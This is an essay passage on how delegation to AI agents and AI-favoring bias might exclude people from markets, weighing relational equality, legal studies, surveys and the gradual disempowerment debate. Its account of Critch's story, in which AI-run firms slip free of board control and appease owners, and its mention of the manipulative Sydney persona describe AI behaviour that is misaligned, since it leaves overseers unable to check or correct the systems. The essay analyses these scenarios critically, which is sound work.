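Pettit's idea has a historical counterpart in coverture, the common-law doctrine under which a married woman in England generally could not make contracts or hold most property in her own name. A rich and considerate husband could have given his wife everything she would have bought for herself, and perhaps a good deal of say over the family's dealings, but she could not have dealt with anyone as a party in her own right. Most people now think coverture wronged even wives who lived in comfort.

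In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, and less about how much each has. Philosophers call this view relational equality. In her account, to take part in the economy as an equal, a person needs, among other things, the right to make contracts, a free choice of occupation and other people's recognition of what she contributes. A monthly payment from the owners of AI agents would not provide any of these.

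In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen imagines a central planner who assigns everyone exactly the job and goods they would have chosen in a free market. Sen thinks people would still have lost something, because the freedom to choose and to trade is part of what they value. A person whose agent always did what she would have done could suffer the same loss.

Anderson thinks society owes people effective access to such roles, which they may choose not to use, so she does not object to delegation itself. On this view, a woman who could sell her own desk but prefers to have an agent do it has lost nothing. If she uses the agent because no buyer will otherwise read her offer, she has lost her standing as someone others will deal with, even if she gets the same $100.

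The importance of any single dealing is harder to judge. Few people feel diminished because a supermarket buys wheat from farmers on their behalf, and many would gladly never haggle over furniture again. The argument is stronger for work, where people spend much of their lives and others see what they can do. Being unable to sell a desk without an agent is a small loss of standing, but someone who also can't apply for a job, rent a home or negotiate a contract without an agent has lost access to much of ordinary economic life.

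### Lawyers, fund managers and people who represent themselves

Defenders of delegation can point out that people already hand over important matters to professionals. Hiring a lawyer to negotiate a divorce does not make someone less of a citizen, and most savers are content to let a fund manager choose their investments.

Delegation can also free people to use their judgment elsewhere. The woman who saves three hours on selling her desk might spend them restoring another one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who lose technical skills through delegation might develop humanistic ones, such as judgment. But it finds no surefire way to stop a machine from always taking over the same task, partly because the machine that frees up the most judgment should often get priority. The benefit also depends on people still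 having something worth deciding. The three hours add less to the woman's choices if she has to use an agent for everything else she might do with them.

Fund managers are a mixed example. A saver in a mutual fund keeps the proceeds from her shares, minus a fee, but gives up control and participation, because the fund usually votes those shares at company meetings. Competition has made many index funds very cheap, as the bargaining model would predict, but it has not given savers back their votes. Few savers mind, perhaps because they never wanted to vote, but the power to influence companies has still moved to the fund managers.

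The comparison with lawyers supports the defenders better, because clients keep more control. Under American rules of professional conduct, a lawyer must follow the client's decision on whether to settle a civil case. The lawyer also owes the client loyalty, as human agents commonly do. Clients generally can't judge legal work well or do it themselves, so these duties and the option to hire a different lawyer give them much of the control that the argument expects to come from their own skill.

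People in the United States also generally have the right to go to court without a lawyer, but this right was a poor fallback for many of the tenants in two studies. In a randomized experiment with low-income tenants, described in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court*, Carroll Seron and colleagues (2001) found that final judgments went against 22 percent of tenants who had a lawyer and 51 percent of those who did not. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, a study of a Massachusetts eviction court, James Greiner and colleagues (2013) found that about two thirds of tenants who were offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of those who got only limited help.

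Most of that difference may come from the work lawyers do, such as raising a defense the tenant didn't know about. If so, unrepresented tenants lost because they presented weaker cases, which is closer to competitive displacement than to exclusion. *The Signaling Effect of Pro Se Status* (2017), by Victor Quintanilla and colleagues, separates the two explanations by changing only whether the claimant had a lawyer. People with legal training valued a discrimination claim less when the claimant had no lawyer, while members of the public did not. Going without professional help can thus count against someone even when the merits of the case are the same, much as human prose counted against products in the experiments on AI deciders.

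Not every legal forum is so hard on unassisted people. Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. An offer of representation from a Harvard student clinic made no clear difference to whether claimants won, and it delayed their cases. Some claimants without an offer found help elsewhere, which would hide part of any benefit. But the judges also question the parties themselves, so claimants don't need to know how to present a case. A marketplace could similarly ask every seller the same few questions about a desk's size and condition, and compare the answers instead of the sellers' prose.

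## From excluded individuals to a general loss of human influence

When the woman loses a sale to AI-favoring bias, her neighbor may make it instead because a chatbot wrote his listing. This creates inequality among people, which can be severe even if people in general lose no influence. In early nineteenth-century Britain, for example, landowners ran the country and only a small minority of adults could vote, but political power still belonged to people.

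The exclusion of some people would become the disempowerment of people in general only if four more conditions held, none of which the experiments on AI-favoring bias tested. First, AI systems would have to do the choosing in a large share of dealings, because otherwise unassisted people could deal with someone else. Second, assisted people would need to have little influence of their own, or they would gain what unassisted people lost. Third, the loss of influence would have to spread from markets to politics and culture, where people could otherwise organize to undo it. Fourth, the loss would have to be too hard to reverse.

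### How much AI systems decide

In 2026, many more people use AI in their dealings than leave decisions to it. *How AI Is Reshaping Talent Acquisition in 2026?* (2026), from SHRM, an association of personnel managers, cites a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of organizations used AI in recruitment. The Independent's *Four in five recruiters using AI to speed up hiring process* (2026) reports that 83 percent of hiring managers use it at some stage. The two figures come from different questions, and a manager who has a chatbot draft a job advertisement may count as a user even if the employer has no screening software.

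Estimates of how much AI decides vary more. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a Resume Genius survey in which 19 percent of hiring managers said AI screens out some candidates using rules that people set. Only 6 percent said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But in MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65 percent of employers said AI automatically rejects some candidates before any person looks at them. Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume both sell résumé-writing tools, so they benefit when applicants worry about screening software. The higher figure may also include simple filters, such as a form that automatically rejects applicants for driving jobs who don't have a license. In that case, the person who wrote the rule made the decision.

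MyPerfectResume also asked employers what share of applicants their AI rejects. About a quarter said up to 25 percent, another quarter said 26 to 50 percent, and 14 percent gave higher figures. If the remaining employers' AI rejects nobody, the average rejection rate across employers is about 15 to 30 percent. So even the more alarming survey suggests that most applications pass the automated stage, though the answers may be guesses.

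Chain Store Age reports that in a late 2025 survey by Avature, a recruitment software company, only 8 percent of hiring professionals trusted AI to make hiring decisions without human oversight. This figure may understate AI's influence, since a recruiter who interviews only the top ten candidates in an AI's ranking would probably still say that she does the hiring.

Shopping shows a similar gap. Visa (2026) surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates and found that 48 percent of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*. Chain Store Age reports that 32 percent of consumers asked by Accenture said they would let an agent make the final choice within set limits before they paid, and 9 percent said they would let it complete purchases alone.

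The software company Salesforce attributed about 20 percent of global online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI and agents, according to the State of AI Report. Agents completed far fewer sales from start to finish, and no major retailer has published a separate figure for those sales. The 20 percent still gives a rough upper limit on the harm to unassisted sellers. If an AI system had made the choice in every one of those sales and had always refused unassisted sellers, the woman with the desk could not have sold to one buyer in five. That would lower what she can expect in the earlier bargaining example from 90.9 to 87.0, or about 4 percent.

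Surveys of shoppers leave out companies' purchasing departments, which could matter more than individual shoppers. Ordering the same screws for a factory every month to a written specification is easier to automate than choosing a sofa for a family, and IBM lists restocking among the tasks that AI agents can do.

### Customers and employers who prefer people

The share of dealings that AI decides might stay low because people would rather deal with people. This is a main objection to the gradual disempowerment thesis, and some evidence supports it. Players in the group bargaining experiment offered less to partners they took for AI. FashionUnited's *7 in 10 US consumers use AI to shop* mentions a study in which 75 percent of consumers were unwilling to let AI complete expensive purchases by itself. Even among Americans who already use AI assistants, 46 percent resist both shopping agents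 and advertising in their assistants, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics*.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition will erode such resistance, because those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't. This depends on whether customers will pay for work done by people. An employer who insists on reading every application has higher costs than a rival who doesn't, and customers may not care. But if customers want a human hairdresser or a hand-built desk, a firm that employs people will keep their business.

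Customers can insist on human work only while they have money. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a preference for human work could protect jobs for a long time if most people still had incomes. Customers' reluctance to use AI can also fade. Visa found that use of AI shopping tools roughly doubled between mid-2024 and early 2026.

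### Firms that trade mainly with one another

The researcher Andrew Critch described how AI-run companies could exclude people without anyone planning it. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and firms that don't use it this way fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and in time those in construction, materials, real estate and utilities form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

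These firms sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that they do harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

In other versions of the story, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate to keep up with their clients. Critch argues that competition to produce leads to the same outcome whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Changing one firm might therefore achieve little.

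A later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, comes closest to the exclusion hypothesis. In it, firms complete deals faster by "preferentially engaging with other fully automated companies". Their motive is speed, so this would be exclusion without a bias toward AI.

Paul Christiano, who also wrote about strategy-stealing, objected in the comments that Critch had not explained why the firms' owners would lose. He argued that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, join the same network and produce as efficiently as any other. It would pay the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. If farmland ran short, an AI chief executive working for people would try to secure some. Christiano asked which decision, by which firm, would go wrong.

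Critch answered that boards would give up control step by step. At first a board meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they cannot agree to stop. Critch also thought it unsafe to treat an AI system that does nearly what people want as if it did exactly what they want, because small errors can compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

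Christiano replied that an AI system that keeps its owners content while moving further from what they want is simply misaligned. He thinks the story describes a failure to make AI serve its owners, and that the remedy is to correct that failure.

They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by continuing to care about people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99 percent of income and one owner reinvests only 95 percent, spending the rest on human needs. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, her share of it would have fallen by about half. If all wealth earns the same steady return, the loss is smaller:

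share she keeps = 10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

She would lose about a third of her share, while her wealth grew almost 7,000-fold. Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run. He worried about an earlier period, when a faction that values production above everything else makes its country slightly faster and rival countries copy it. Christiano asked why that faction would outgrow people who cared about human welfare but invested just as shrewdly, and they did not settle the question.

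Neither Christiano nor Critch doubted that automated firms could trade with one another on a large scale. Christiano seems right that this alone does not hurt owners, and Critch's story needs boards that cannot realistically check what their firms do. Such boards would have only nominal control, which an ordinary seller could also end up with by delegating. But their debate is mostly about shareholders. An unassisted supplier would lose her customers as soon as the firms began to trade preferentially with one another, even if owners kept full control of their firms. The owners would gain at her expense, which is again inequality among people.

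### Ownership as protection

Christiano's argument is one form of a common objection that people will keep their influence because they own the firms, the land and the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, because owning the old kind of wealth was not enough when new wealth grew so fast.

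The example supports part of the reply. The aristocrats lost influence to other people, and many of them stayed rich. They also owned the wrong assets, whereas someone today can buy shares in the companies that build AI. A more basic problem is that ownership depends on courts and police. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that people become too weak to defend their property rights. Ownership would then protect people only as long as the state enforced it.

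Most people also own too little for their assets to help them much. A translator with no clients and $5,000 in an index fund owns a small share of the automated economy, but it would not pay her rent for long. If ownership became the main source of influence, people with large holdings could keep their influence, and almost everyone else would depend on public payments funded by taxes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

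Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as they do now or better, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Growth is fast, and an increasing share of it goes into things like computing infrastructure for purposes people neither chose nor understand. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

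A larger income does not always prevent an absolute loss of influence. Suppose people's share of the economy's income falls from 60 percent to 6 percent while the economy grows twentyfold. Their total income doubles, and one woman's income rises from $40,000 to $80,000. If her rent also doubles, from $10,000 to $20,000, she has lost only relative influence. But if AI-run firms seeking land for power plants and data centers bid her rent up to $90,000, she cannot afford a home. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that suppliers might stop making goods that people need, because AI-run buyers are more profitable to serve.

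Exclusion could plausibly contribute to relative disempowerment, for example if AI agents traded only with each other and their profits went to human shareholders. It could hardly cause absolute disempowerment on its own, because an assistant that prefers AI prose doesn't compete with people for scarce resources such as farmland, and the sellers it favors are mostly people who use chatbots. Absolute disempowerment requires such competition, and it requires that even people with AI assistance lose income. Both result from machines being more productive than people.

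A person without an agent could still end up in serious need if landlords, employers and shops dealt only with agents. This would be a grave wrong to her. A public library could probably solve the problem by offering an agent to anyone who asked, as long as the agents were cheap and landlords accepted them.

Some people doubt that relative disempowerment would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society run well by kind AI systems. It worries that people might hand over control unintentionally, in a way that few would endorse. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural position of disempowered humans to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new means of making and sharing their art but remain marginal in the states they live in. Those peoples lost their position to other people, largely by force, but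 their example shows that a culture can flourish while having little influence over the society around it.

### From markets to politics and culture

The most obvious objection to the wider thesis is that people who lost their place in the market could still vote, and humans would still control the law. If software rejected the job applications of half of all adults, they would be a large group of voters and could demand that a person review every rejection.

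Kulveit and colleagues reply that a government that could tax AI-run firms would need its voters less. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for taxes and soldiers. Paying people an income could make the problem worse by making them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

Exclusion reduces the state's reliance on people only if AI-run firms take the business from both the woman and her neighbor. If the neighbor makes the sale instead, he owes the tax on it, and the state needs him as much as it used to need her. The reply may also overstate how much taxes explain. Politicians court pensioners for their votes, even though pensioners often receive more from the state than they pay in. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old, so their case doesn't show how a state would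 treat a population in which hardly anyone worked.

Force is a more serious concern than revenue. Governments have always relied on police officers and soldiers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could take over much of this work. If that happened, the legal right to vote would lose its last practical guarantee, even if every marketplace treated unassisted people fairly.

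Economic losses can also lead to political losses through lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. Companies that profited from closed markets could likewise pay to keep them legal. But they would face well-funded opponents as long as assisted people and human-run firms still earned substantial income.

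Exclusion could operate directly in culture. If AI systems choose which songs, essays and news stories people see, and favor those made by other AI systems, human writers lose their audience just as the woman loses her buyers. Kulveit and colleagues expect human creators to start tailoring their work to AI preferences, much as they already do for social media recommendation algorithms. Their early example of something that spreads easily among AI systems is Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users' posts and news reports about Sydney became part of later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could bring out the character in other companies' models. The harm was small, and most of the spreading was done by people who found Sydney funny or alarming.

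### Whether the loss could be reversed

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and every realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet that definition, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems they could use, and institutions able to change the arrangement. They add that each step from delegation to permanent loss needs its own evidence.

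AI-favoring bias is among the easier problems to undo. A simple instruction reduced it in the résumé experiments, and a marketplace could replace its software without anyone's permission. The loss of skill among people the bias had kept out of work would last longer, though younger people could still train. If firms traded only with one another and people depended on that trade, it would be harder to undo. In one version of Critch's story, governments cannot shut down the production web without fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who need them to survive.

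Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions might never recover. Governments spend on visible crises, so experts in long-term problems leave or get moved to emergencies. Once too few remain, rebuilding their departments competes for funding with the next crisis and with AI systems that seem to do the work more cheaply. Elections continue, but officials can no longer judge the recommendations they approve. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions.

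These figures come from equations, not from data on any government, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes a threshold below which recovery is not worthwhile, but countries have rebuilt their civil services after wars, at great expense, once they badly needed them. They could do it because enough people still had the skills or could learn them from others, and that might no longer be true after decades of delegation.

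Governments might also act in time. In the discussion of Critch's story, Carl Shulman argued that a handful of powerful states could force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of a coming disaster. States have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more societies would keep loosening their control over AI until humanity died out. Neither view rests on much evidence, and Shulman's depends on the AI advisers being honest.

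Leaders would also need to know how much influence people had already lost. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Employers could contribute to the first measure by recording how many applicants software rejects before anyone reads their applications, and retailers could contribute to the second by publishing the sales that AI agents complete.
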